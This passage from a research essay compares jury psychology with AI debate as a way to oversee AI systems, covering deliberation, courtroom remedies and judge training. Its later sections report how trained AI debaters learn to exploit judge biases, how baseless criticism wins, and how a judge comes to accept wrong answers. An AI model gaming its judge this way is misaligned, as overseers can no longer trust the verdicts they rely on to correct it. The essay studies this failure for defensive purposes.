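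People can therefore learn who has good reason to be sure by talking to each other, although a formula can use the same information without a conversation. The students also had more to gain from talking than debate judges do, because each student had seen different evidence. Debate judges all read the same transcript, so they can only point out what the others missed.

### The case against free deliberation

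In *Should Juries Deliberate?*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that real juries should stop deliberating freely. His argument rests partly on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the jury grows. Jurors who persuade one another are no longer independent, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

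Hedden accepts the objection that jurors who vote separately still aren't independent, because they have all heard the same trial, and draws on work by Dietrich and List (2004). A larger jury that votes separately is more likely to reach the verdict the evidence supports, provided each juror is more likely than not to identify that verdict. But adding jurors won't correct for misleading evidence.

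This limit matters for AI debate because every judge reads speeches by debaters trying to persuade them. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, only 29% of judges got the briefcase story right. By the same arithmetic as before, a majority of three such judges would be right about 20% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse.

Hedden also gives several practical reasons to distrust deliberation:

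- Jurors may give in to social pressure. Waters and Hans (2009) surveyed about 3,500 jurors and found that 38% of juries had at least one member who would privately have decided against the jury's main verdict.
- Early speakers can start a cascade. In an experiment by Anderson and Holt (1997), people privately drew a ball from an urn that was either mostly red or mostly white, and then announced their guesses in turn. If the first two people guess red, the third should reasonably do the same even after drawing a white ball, and so should everyone after that. The group then seems to agree on the basis of only two draws.
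- Some people talk more than others. On juries, men and people of higher social status tend to speak more, whether or not they have understood the evidence better.
- The benefit to memory may be small. Pritchard and Keenan (2002) found that deliberation improved mock jurors' memories only slightly, while making them more confident regardless of accuracy.

These are good reasons for concern, but they don't show that separate votes would produce better verdicts. The jurors who privately disagreed may have been wrong, or may just have wanted to go home. Many of Hedden's examples of groups that succeed without discussion involve other tasks, such as guessing the weight of an ox. Hedden acknowledges that the jury theorem does not imply that separate voters will do better than a group that talks. Discussion might improve each person's judgment enough to make up for the lost independence, and only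 experiments can show whether it does.

Hedden suggests three replacements for jury deliberation. Jurors could vote in secret, each state a probability of guilt for the court to average, or use the Delphi method, in which they answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Because jurors using the Delphi method all answer at the same time, nobody's view can set off a cascade within a round.

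### When talking improves estimates

The best-known evidence in favour of discussion comes from a public event in Buenos Aires. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered eight questions alone. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

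On the questions they had discussed, people's final estimates had 31% less error on average than their first ones. On the four questions they hadn't discussed, the error of the averaged estimates fell by less than 3%, so a second try alone doesn't explain the improvement. Averaging the answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the first estimates of 1,400 individuals. In a follow-up, 100 students said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments.

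However, a single group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five separate estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no more accurate than the average of ten. The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues averaged three or more groups. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so the groups' errors partly cancelled out when averaged.

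The chat-room experiment therefore doesn't contradict the Buenos Aires result. Carro and colleagues measured how accurate people were after one discussion and did not combine the answers of several groups that had discussed the same debate. A panel of 15 judges might do well if it split into three groups of five that talked separately and then combined their conclusions, but nobody has tried this with debates.

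### Why verdicts differ from estimates

Even so, what works for estimates may not work for verdicts. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) explains that people who disagree about a number can settle on one in between, but people choosing between two answers have no such compromise. Those who already agree with the majority have little reason to switch, so most of the people who change their minds come from the minority, and the majority grows whether or not it is right.

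They tested this with groups of 20 people who answered factual questions with two possible answers, saw how the others had answered, and answered again. In the 33 groups where most people were right at first, accuracy rose by an average of 9.3 points. In the 26 where most were wrong, it fell by an average of 6.3 points. People who were wrong changed their answers more often than people who were right (21% against 13%), but not often enough to prevent the average drop in groups that started with a wrong majority.

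Exchanging numbers before voting doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose debater A is right, and five judges each state a probability that A is right. After talking, they all move their estimates towards the middle of the group, but the best-informed judge moves less than the one who was furthest from the truth.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Average | Votes for A |
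|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 95% | 52% | 40% | 25% | 8% | 44% | 2 of 5 |
| After discussion | 80% | 48% | 44% | 36% | 27% | 47% | 1 of 5 |

The average has moved closer to the truth, but the majority for the wrong answer has grown because Judge 2 moved four points, just enough to cross the 50% line. The average is still on the wrong side of that line, but it shows that the panel is close to undecided, while a four-to-one vote looks decisive.

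Becker and colleagues recommend keeping people independent if the group has to vote, and letting them learn from each other if it can decide another way. For debate judges, this suggests averaging stated probabilities if they have talked, and counting votes only if they haven't. But participants in the two-answer experiment saw only each other's answers, not the reasons for them. A debate judge who can show the others that a debater misquoted the text might be able to correct a wrong majority.

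### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues found the same pull towards the majority in discussions among AI judges. They instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time and majority judges 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

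Judges in the minority were no more likely to keep their answer when it was correct. When agreement was optional, judges given a true belief gave up a correct minority answer 26% of the time, and judges given a false belief gave up a wrong one 18% of the time. This difference could be due to chance.

Discussion clearly helped only in panels of seven different models with different demographic profiles, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%. Panels of seven copies of the same model went from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. The researchers varied the models and profiles together, so they can't tell which helped. Human panels are always mixed to some extent, since people know different things, but the people in the chat rooms still gained nothing from talking.

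### What this means for the jury-based prediction

Jury research predicts that discussion will strengthen the majority's view, right or wrong, and raise confidence. The human results support the prediction about confidence. They show no average effect on accuracy, but they are too imprecise to rule out a loss of about six points or a gain of about five.

An average change near zero is compatible with the prediction, because improvements in rooms where most people were initially right could have cancelled out losses in the others. To check this, researchers would have to group the rooms by their members' first answers, but Carro and colleagues report only overall figures.

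The small number of changed answers suggests that majorities had less influence than they have on juries. If the 127 people had judged independently in rooms of three, about 30 would have been outnumbered two to one, though the true number was probably lower because people who read the same arguments tend to make the same mistakes. Only 13 people changed their answers. But a jury usually has to agree on a verdict, and these groups were free to disagree. Members of the AI panels gave way to the majority much more often when they had to agree, and people might too.

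A larger experiment could narrow the range. If about one person in ten changes their answer during discussion, as happened here, detecting a five-point effect on accuracy would take more than 300 people, and still more because people in the same room influence each other.

In the meantime, developers can collect every judge's answer before any discussion starts. This takes almost no extra work and preserves information that is useful in training. In the example from Kenton and colleagues, a debater who wins six votes out of eight receives a reward of 0.75. If the judges had talked until all eight sided with that debater, the reward would have been 1, the same as in a clear case. Hedden considers a similar idea for courts, in which the severity of a sentence would depend on how many jurors had voted to convict.

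## Which courtroom remedies might help debate judges?

Courts have tried many ways of helping jurors, but few have clearly improved jurors' decisions, and researchers have rarely tested any of them on debate judges. The best-supported remedies have modest benefits. Taking notes helps mock jurors remember the evidence, and hearing the law before the evidence helps juries apply it. Letting jurors ask questions or discuss the case during the trial mainly makes them feel better informed. The most promising option for AI debate may be to test judges on debates with known answers and then select or train them, which courts can't do.

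### Instructions

The simplest remedy for early commitment is to ask people to keep an open mind. Carlson and Russo's mock jurors watched a court video that gave this advice, but they still distorted the evidence towards the side they preferred. The study had no comparison group that skipped the video, so the advice may have helped a little.

Devine and colleagues found six studies of instructions about what juries should or should not do. Telling jurors to ignore something generally failed and sometimes had the opposite effect. In an experiment by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), an instruction to disregard pretrial publicity did not reduce its influence. Jurors were more responsive when the instruction gave them something to do. Smith and Kassin (1993) gave evenly divided juries a "dynamite charge", which urges a deadlocked jury to try again for a verdict. These juries finished sooner and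 deadlocked less often, though their verdicts may not have been better.

This suggests that warning debate judges not to be swayed by jargon would achieve little. Telling them to find the quotation that supports each claim is more likely to help. None of the debate experiments described here compared judges who received such instructions with judges who did not.

Trial judges traditionally explain the law after the evidence, when jurors may already have decided what matters. Explaining it first should give jurors a framework for sorting the evidence as they hear it. According to Devine and colleagues, a field experiment by Heuer and Penrod (1989) found that early instruction helped juries evaluate evidence by the legal rules, but did not improve their memory of it or change verdicts. In a mock civil case, Bourgeois and others (1995) found that juries with early instructions awarded higher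 damages, though it is unclear whether the higher awards were better. Wording the instructions more simply also helps somewhat, but jurors still understand them poorly.

Debate experiments already explain the task first, so judges have less to gain from this remedy. But Michael and colleagues found that the judge had misunderstood the question in 17% of the mistaken verdicts after human debates, or about four debates. Asking judges to restate the question before they read any speeches would take little time and might prevent some of these mistakes.

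### Notes and questions

In an unusual experiment on real juries, Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, randomly assigned whether jurors could take notes or submit written questions to witnesses in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials. Heuer and Penrod (1996), in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*, report no harmful consequences in this experiment or an earlier one in Wisconsin.

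The benefits are less certain. The Jury Expert reports that jurors in the two experiments asked an average of 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial, less than one per hour, and felt better informed when allowed to ask them. Feeling better informed is weak evidence of a better decision. Devine and colleagues found no study in which notes or questions affected how often juries convicted or found a defendant liable, and they conclude that any benefit to deliberation is probably modest and may be limited to long or complex trials. Unchanged verdict rates could still hide an improvement, because a better-informed jury wouldn't necessarily favour either side more often.

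The evidence that notes improve memory is stronger. Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson tested this with mock jurors in *Notetaking Can Aid Juror Recall* (1994), and Lorek et al. (2019) conclude from several such studies that note-taking helps people recall a trial. Notes could help because writing them makes people think harder about what they hear, or because people can reread them later. Lorek et al. cite two studies in which having the notes at hand did not significantly improve recall, so the benefit seems to come from writing them. Debate judges usually have a transcript and don't need notes as a record, but summarising each speech might still help them understand it.

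Questions play a larger role in debate than in court, because a debate judge can use them to steer the argument. Michael and colleagues first tried debates where the judge could not intervene. Judges sometimes stayed confused about basic points, while honest debaters overestimated how convincing they had been and ended the debate too early. These impressions came from pilot sessions, not a controlled comparison, but they explain why the researchers let judges ask questions in the main study.

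One of their transcripts shows how questions can help. The judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge put only 30% on the correct answer, because the honest debater didn't seem to have mentioned the weapons. The judge then asked this debater how a stolen ambulance fitted into the story, and asked the opponent for a longer quotation. Over the next two rounds, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge ended 99% sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer misled the judge. Michael and colleagues chose this example because it was interesting, so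 it doesn't show how often questions help.

### A compulsory extra round

The judge in that debate would have been wrong if they had stopped after the opening statements. Jurors can't leave a trial early, but the New York judges could end a debate when they chose, and about a third of their mistakes after human debates involved stopping after one round or immediately after changing their minds.

Michael and colleagues suggest making judges continue for at least one more round in both situations. These cases account for about eight of the 154 debates. If an extra round had corrected them all and changed no other verdict, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some judges would have stayed wrong and others might have abandoned a right answer.

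The scoring system already gave judges a reason to continue. A judge who was 90% sure could expect a better score, even after the penalty for continuing, if another round would raise their confidence to 92%. The researchers suspect that the time and effort of another round discouraged judges anyway. They suggest a larger reward for being right as an alternative to a compulsory round.

### Discussion during the trial

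American courts have traditionally barred jurors from discussing the evidence until the trial ends, in case they make up their minds too soon. In 1995 the Arizona Supreme Court allowed jurors in civil trials to discuss it during breaks, as long as all the jurors were present and nobody formed a final opinion. The court also let researchers test the change by randomly assigning some juries to the old rule.

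In *Speaking rights*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and Munsterman conclude that discussion may help jurors understand the evidence and does not appear to make them prejudge the case. Devine and colleagues summarise early results in which jurors and trial judges generally thought the discussions beneficial, while attorneys and litigants were less enthusiastic. Those results are opinions about the reform, whose effect on verdicts was still unclear.

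Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* describes a 2018 mock-jury experiment by Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung, in which some juries discussed the case after the plaintiff's evidence and before the defendant's. This had a large effect on verdicts. Overall, the proportion of juries that found for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between those that could talk at this stage and those that could not. Jurors gave more weight to evidence that came after the discussion, apparently because they felt they had "already covered" what came before. The expected danger had been that they would commit to the side they heard first.

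This recency effect could also explain why the field research found no bias. The effect favors whichever side the later evidence helps more. If that is the plaintiff in some trials and the defendant in others, discussion can bias individual verdicts but hardly change the average across many trials. Kerr and Jung advise keeping the traditional ban on discussion until researchers know more.

No debate experiment described here let judges talk between rounds. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people talked only after the debate. If judges paused to talk, a debater could save a misleading claim until after the pause, when the judges would give it more weight. Swapping the order of speeches within each round would not prevent this.

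### How a group discusses the evidence

Some juries are verdict-driven, meaning they vote as soon as they enter the jury room and then argue about the verdicts, while evidence-driven juries review the evidence first and vote later. In a 1983 study of mock juries by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, 28% were verdict-driven, 35% were evidence-driven and 38% mixed the two styles. Reviewing the evidence first could help jurors who have not yet publicly committed themselves, and give a dissenter time to explain an overlooked fact before facing a majority. But careful juries may be more likely to choose this style, so comparing juries that chose different styles doesn't show which style is better.

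Reardon avoided this problem by assigning mock juries a style for discussions of about 30 minutes. Students in evidence-driven juries formed more consistent stories for the prosecution when the defence had presented its case in story order, while those in verdict-driven juries did so when the prosecution had used that order. Among community members, the pattern was reversed. These results are too inconsistent to support recommending either style to debate judges.

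In another experiment, Kameda (1991) assigned mock juries different ways of combining their opinions on two legal criteria. The procedure affected how often they found the defendant liable, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the law required both criteria or just one. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. In an invented case, a company is liable only if it was careless and its carelessness caused an injury.

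| | Was it careless? | Did that cause the injury? | Is it liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Juror 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The jurors find the company liable if they vote on each point, but clear it if they vote on the verdict. Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each juror's judgment on each point has an independent 70% chance of being right. When the company is liable, voting on each point gives the right verdict 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the verdict. When the company was careless but did not cause the injury, voting on each point is right 83% of the time, compared with 89% for voting on the verdict.

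A panel of debate judges would face the same choice if an answer depended on several disputed claims. Developers should choose a method before seeing the votes. They could also combine an evidence-driven discussion with independent voting by recording each judge's answer privately and keeping the answers hidden until the group has reviewed the evidence.

### Considering the opposite and using checklists

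To counter distortion, a judge could write down the best reason their preferred answer might be wrong before giving a verdict. Psychologists call this considering the opposite. The mock-jury evidence for it is indirect. The experiment by Stasser and others suggests that new counterarguments can change jurors' minds, but not that they make jurors more accurate.

In a debate, the opponent already gives reasons against the judge's preferred answer, much as an opposing expert does in court, so considering the opposite may help more in consultancy, where the judge hears only one side. In their feedback sessions, the New York participants came up with a version of this. They advised judges to ask the consultant about the opposing account and for evidence that disproved the other answer. Either question makes a dishonest consultant say more, which gives the judge more chances to catch a contradiction.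 Michael and colleagues did not measure whether judges who followed the advice did better.

Checklists make people consider several things before they decide. Liu and colleagues report that Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) proposed them for trial judges, who also rely too much on intuition, and that such aids have reduced the variation between different trial judges' decisions. That consistency is useful, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most judges in the briefcase debate accused the wrong man, so a checklist that led every judge to agree with the majority would have made all their verdicts wrong.

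Liu and colleagues suggest that debate judges assess each side's evidence, logic and replies to the opponent before choosing a winner. They have not tested this checklist, but it might have prevented some of the mistakes in New York, where judges sometimes overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. It would help less when the honest debater had left out important evidence, unless it also reminded the judge to ask for that evidence.

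Making judges read carefully may not be enough. The detective judges had to read the speeches in order, spend a minimum time on each and mark it as read, but barely half of them named the culprit. If judges use a checklist to see whether a debater has replied to every objection, debaters may learn during training to reply to each one, however weakly.

### Selecting and training judges

Lawyers try to pick favourable jurors, but Devine and colleagues conclude that few personal characteristics predict verdicts well. Even authoritarian attitudes, one of the better predictors, correlated at less than 0.2 with jurors' preferred verdicts across 20 studies. Predicting which side someone will favour is also different from predicting whether they will be right. Unlike courts, developers can test debate judges on questions with known answers.

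Judges seem to differ in skill. Two of the New York judges made no mistakes, but a few judges will do unusually well by chance. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for this. Its estimates imply that a typical judge was right about 86% of the time and that roughly two thirds of judges had a true accuracy between 80% and 90%. These figures are rough because there were only 19 participants. The researchers found much more variation between judges when GPT-4 acted as a consultant.

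Identifying the better judges takes many debates. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 80%. If each judges 20 test debates, the weaker judge will score at least as well as the stronger one about a quarter of the time. With 100 debates each, this will happen about 3% of the time. Asking people about their experience would be quicker, but experience did not predict accuracy in the detective study.

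A developer could select verdicts instead of judges, using only those in which the judge was confident. These were more often right in Carro and colleagues' study, but judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 for only 27.6% of answers. At that rate, a developer would need about 360 judgments to get 100 usable ones. Training on these verdicts would also reward debaters for making judges feel certain, which could weaken the link between confidence and accuracy.

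Practice with feedback is the remedy most clearly associated with good results, though nobody has shown that it caused them. After each New York debate, the judge saw the correct answer and wrote down why they had been right or wrong. Leaderboards ranked the judges by their average score. The group also met to review debates that had gone wrong, but these meetings probably contributed little to the 84% figure. They became regular only after the participants had a lot of experience with human debates, and they mostly covered consultancies and AI debaters.

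The detective judges had one practice round with immediate feedback, and their accuracy was close to chance. One round may be too little, or the scripted debates may have been too hard for practice to help. An experimenter could test whether feedback helps by giving many judges the same practice debates, telling only half of them the answers, and comparing the two groups on new questions. Some of the new questions should cover unfamiliar subjects, because judges might have learned only the habits of particular debaters or question writers.

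The times in the last column of the table are rough estimates, except where the studies give a figure.

| Remedy | Jury evidence | Debate evidence | Cost in judge time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to keep an open mind | Distortion remains; instructions to ignore things usually fail | Not tested | Less than a minute |
| Instructions before the evidence | Better use of legal rules in one field experiment, with no change in recall or verdicts | Already usual, but effect not measured | None, if only the timing changes |
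| Taking notes | Better recall in mock trials | Not tested | A few minutes |
| Asking questions | Jurors feel better informed; no known effect on verdicts | Pilot debates without questions were more confusing | Often another round |
| Compulsory extra round | No equivalent | Might have prevented up to a third of New York mistakes; not tested | One round, only when a judge would stop too soon |
| Discussion during the trial | Jurors like it, but it biased mock juries towards later evidence | Not tested | Several minutes per break for every judge |
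| Evidence-driven discussion | Inconsistent effects; no evidence of better verdicts | Not tested | About 30 minutes in Reardon's mock juries |
| Considering the opposite | Indirect | Experienced judges recommend it for consultancy; effect not measured | A minute or two |
| Checklist | Less variation between trial judges | Proposed but not tested | A few minutes |
| Selecting judges | Personal characteristics predict verdicts poorly | Judges differ in skill, but past experience did not predict accuracy | Dozens of test debates per judge |
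| Practice with feedback | Jurors rarely get any | High accuracy among practised judges, but no untrained comparison group | Dozens of debates, which can also serve as the selection test |

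## Where does the comparison with juries break down?

The most serious difference between jury trials and AI debate is training. A lawyer argues before a jury once, but an AI debater can practise on the same judge thousands of times, and training rewards whatever wins. A bias that has little effect in a mock trial could then decide most debates. The other differences matter less, and some make mock jurors a better guide to debate judges than to real jurors.

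### Influence and error

Jury researchers can usually show that something changed a verdict, but not that it made the verdict wrong. DNA tests or confessions can reveal the truth later, but Bornstein and Greene stress how rare this is. Civil verdicts are even harder to check, because many depend on matters of degree, such as how careless a company was.

Something can influence verdicts without lowering accuracy. Suppose debate judges are right 70% of the time, and some feature of a speech wins the side that uses it ten more verdicts in every hundred. Accuracy is 80% when only the honest side uses it and 60% when only the dishonest side does. If each side uses it in half of the debates, accuracy still averages 70%. The rhetorical devices in Liu and colleagues' detective debates worked roughly like this.

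An effect found in juries predicts errors in AI debate only if there is some reason it would help the wrong side more. The story model gives such a reason, since a debater who can invent facts may find it easier to tell a complete story. The findings on speaking order don't meet this condition, because nothing ties the wrong answer to speaking first or last.

Trials also include an unusual number of close cases. Bornstein and Greene point out that the parties tend to settle or drop a one-sided case, or agree on a guilty plea, before a jury hears it. Mock trials can be just as close, like the libel case Holyoak and Simon used. Biases change the most verdicts when the sides are evenly matched, so jury research probably overstates how many answers biases would change in a set of questions that includes easy ones.

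Debate experiments can measure accuracy only because researchers choose questions they can already answer. Developers who use debate on questions that nobody can settle will, like jury researchers, see which side won without knowing whether it should have won.

### The burden of proof

In a criminal trial, jurors should acquit unless the prosecution proves its case beyond reasonable doubt. A debate judge picks the likelier answer, so the same bias changes decisions in different cases. Suppose jurors convict when they are at least 90% sure of guilt, and an irrelevant fact makes everyone ten points surer of it. The fact changes the verdicts only of jurors who were between 80% and 90% sure. In a debate between two answers, the same shift changes the decisions of judges who were between 40% and 50% sure of the answer it favors.

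| Belief in guilt without the fact | Belief with the fact | Criminal verdict | Verdict if the likelier side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | Not guilty either way | Changes |
| 85% | 95% | Changes | Guilty either way |

A criminal mock trial can therefore miss a bias that would change the result of a debate. Civil trials are a closer guide, because the plaintiff normally only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. The PCB cancer trial's findings about verdicts are therefore easier to apply to debate than those from Engel and colleagues' theft case.

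Juries also seem to favour defendants more than trial judges do. Heuer and Penrod compared the two in a sample of criminal trials. According to *Jury*, an encyclopedia entry on jurors' behaviour, the jury and the trial judge agreed in 74% of cases. In 23% the jury favoured acquittal and the trial judge favoured conviction, and in 3% the reverse was true. Debate judges should not favour one side in this way when both debaters have the same task.

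A similar imbalance can return if the debaters have different tasks. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, one debater proposes an answer, the other criticises it, and the judge decides whether the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The proposer has something like the prosecution's burden, which makes research on criminal juries more relevant.

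### Transcripts, repetition and feedback

Most debate judges can reread what each side wrote, which should weaken any effect that depends on forgetting. Rereading should reduce distortion less, because a judge can misread a speech the same way again.

Judging many debates could make judges more or less accurate. Practice with feedback may have helped the New York judges, but jurors rarely get either. But Voudouris and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among the main bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. A judge on the fortieth transcript of the day may skim, and so rely more on presentation. Most jurors decide a single case, so jury research offers little evidence about this kind of fatigue, and none of the debate experiments described here measured it.

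### Do mock jurors behave like real ones?

Most of the predictions come from mock juries, so they also depend on how well mock jurors represent real ones. In *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, Bornstein (1999) reviewed the 113 jury simulations that the journal *Law and Human Behavior* published in its first 20 years. Students played the jurors in 65% of them, and 55% presented the trial in writing. Only two used live actors. The share with student jurors grew over those 20 years, and video became slightly less common.

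Bornstein then looked for experiments, in any journal, that tested whether these shortcuts matter.

| Comparison | Studies | Verdicts differed overall | Some other effect differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and other adults | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| Written, recorded and live trials | 11 | 3 | 1 |

The last column matters more for AI debate. If students acquit more often than other adults, that has little bearing on debates, but if speaking order influenced students and not other adults, we would have reason to doubt the prediction about speaking order. Differences of the second kind were rare. In one of the exceptions, the presence of a weapon at the crime affected experienced jurors' judgments of an eyewitness case more than it affected students' judgments.

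The differences in overall verdicts followed no strong pattern either. Students were usually a little more lenient. One study found more guilty verdicts when the trial was more realistic, and another found fewer.

Bornstein concludes that the shortcuts may not matter much. This is reasonable but uncertain, because finding no significant difference is weak evidence when studies are small. Suppose an experiment has 100 students and 100 other adults, and half of each group see a version of the case with some biasing feature. The difference between the feature's effect on students and its effect on other adults would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. The experiment could easily find no significant difference even if the feature moved students' verdicts by 20 points and had no effect on other adults.

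Some evidence suggests that student samples understate the influence of existing attitudes. Bornstein cites a 1993 meta-analysis by Narby, Cutler and Moran, which found that authoritarian attitudes predicted verdicts better among other adults than among students. These attitudes were also more strongly linked to judgments of the defendant in live trials than in less realistic ones. Carlson and Russo likewise found greater distortion among prospective jurors than among students. Predictions based on student samples may therefore understate the effect of prior beliefs.

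*Reality check* (McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman, 2010) found a clearer difference between 138 students and a more representative sample of 240 mock jurors in a hearing on whether to detain a sexually violent offender. The students scored higher on a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard, and their verdicts were related to their style of thinking. People who join debate experiments at a university may differ from the public in the same way.

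Bornstein also warns that researchers know less about two other shortcuts. Mock jurors often don't deliberate, and their verdicts have no real consequences. Both are serious problems for predicting what a court will do, but they are less serious for AI debate. An online debate judge works in almost the same conditions as a typical mock juror, who reads a short written case alone, decides it in one sitting, and knows that nobody will go to prison. The predictions about discussion are the exception, because they have to come from studies in which mock jurors deliberated.

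### How training enlarges a small bias

A mock-jury experiment measures how much a bias changes verdicts on the material that the researchers happened to write. Training changes the material. It does so in a few steps:

1. The debater produces many speeches, which vary partly by chance.
2. A few contain some pattern that makes this judge more likely to be wrong.
3. Those speeches win more often, so they earn more reward.
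4. Training makes speeches like them more common.
5. The next batch therefore contains more of them, and the cycle repeats.

The debater doesn't need to understand the judge or intend to deceive anyone, and the developer doesn't need to know that the bias exists.

Suppose a dishonest debater wins 20% of its debates when its speech lacks the pattern and 90% when its speech contains it. At first, 1% of its speeches contain the pattern. Each round of training weights each kind of speech by how often it wins, which multiplies the odds of using the pattern by 4.5.

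| Round of training | Speeches with the pattern | Dishonest side's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% |
| 2 | 17% | 32% |
| 3 | 48% | 54% |
| 4 | 81% | 76% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% |

The judge is the same in every row. Before training, the bias adds only 0.7 percentage points to the dishonest side's win rate, and an experiment comparing ordinary debates with debates free of the pattern would need roughly 100,000 debates to detect the difference reliably. Researchers could detect it with far fewer if they knew which pattern to test. Jury research is useful for suggesting which patterns to test, but the size of an effect in a mock trial is a poor guide to its size after training.

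Real training moves in smaller steps, and the opponent also learns. If the honest debater finds a reply that cuts the pattern's win rate from 90% to 10%, speeches with the pattern do worse than ordinary ones, and training makes them rarer. This is the main reason to expect debate to resist exploitation better than a single adviser would, but it works only if such a reply exists and the judge accepts it.

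A debater may also learn a judge's biases more easily than the subject of the debate. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, systems trained on an AI judge's verdicts earned almost as much reward on new mathematics problems as on the ones they had practised. The drop on new problems was much larger for a system trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. A debater that discovers a weakness on a few questions could then use it on many.

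Some judge exploitation can happen without any training. Suppose one speech in 50 would fool the judge, and a debater can test its speeches on the judge before choosing one. The chance that at least one fools the judge is 2% with one speech, 18% with ten and 87% with 100. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of selection with AI debaters and judges in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, and found that choosing the best of ten was enough to exploit the judge in some cases.

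The closest evidence from human judges is more reassuring. In Khan and colleagues' study, the judges did well even though an AI model had selected the arguments for persuasiveness. But the model was only predicting what would persuade a judge, and no debater was trained on the human verdicts.

### What happens when debaters train on AI judges

Every experiment described here that trained systems on a judge's verdicts used an AI judge. These experiments show how such training can affect a judge in general, but they can't show which human weaknesses the systems would learn to exploit.

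In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school mathematics problems. An AI judge saw each solution but not the correct answer, and no opponent criticised the solution. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge. The judge accepted more answers as training went on in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. Under one judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

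Directly rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about five points, so the judge seems to have been the obstacle for that model. The smaller model showed no clear improvement under either reward.

Before training, the most accurate judge accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers by a fixed standard. Later in training, it accepted about half by the same standard, while the other judges accepted 76% to 99%. If human judges are similar, selecting skilled ones for debates would reduce this problem but not prevent it.

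Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic helps by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics problems, with a fixed, weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With a critic, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer. Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by a system trained on the correct answers.

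Two points is a modest gain, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't know the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. The result comes from only seven training runs, three without a critic and four with one.

When the researchers weakened the judge, exploitation began sooner, but letting the proposer reply to the critic made up for much of the loss. Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution.

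Another of their experiments concerns how an honest debater can get a correct point across. They rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned slowly, although one with the same starting abilities could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn what worked. A similar difficulty arose with people in OpenAI's physics debates.

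Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that a proposer's answers can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. They trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. With the weaker of two judges, the proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, but less than when the reward was based on the correct answers. In the longer form of debate, the judge rejected more and more correct answers because the critic had learned to win with baseless criticism. This also happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

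A judge can be wrong most of the time and still steer training towards correct answers. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of correct answers and 98% of wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are correct, the judge will be right only 36% of the time. But a correct answer is still five times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one (10% against 2%).

Training with AI debate also differs from a court because the verdict is only a training signal, whereas a wrong verdict in court is itself the harm. The developer keeps the proposer's answer and discards the rest of the debate. A bias that hurts right and wrong answers about equally therefore does less damage than you would expect from the judge's accuracy, while a bias that specifically helps wrong answers does more.

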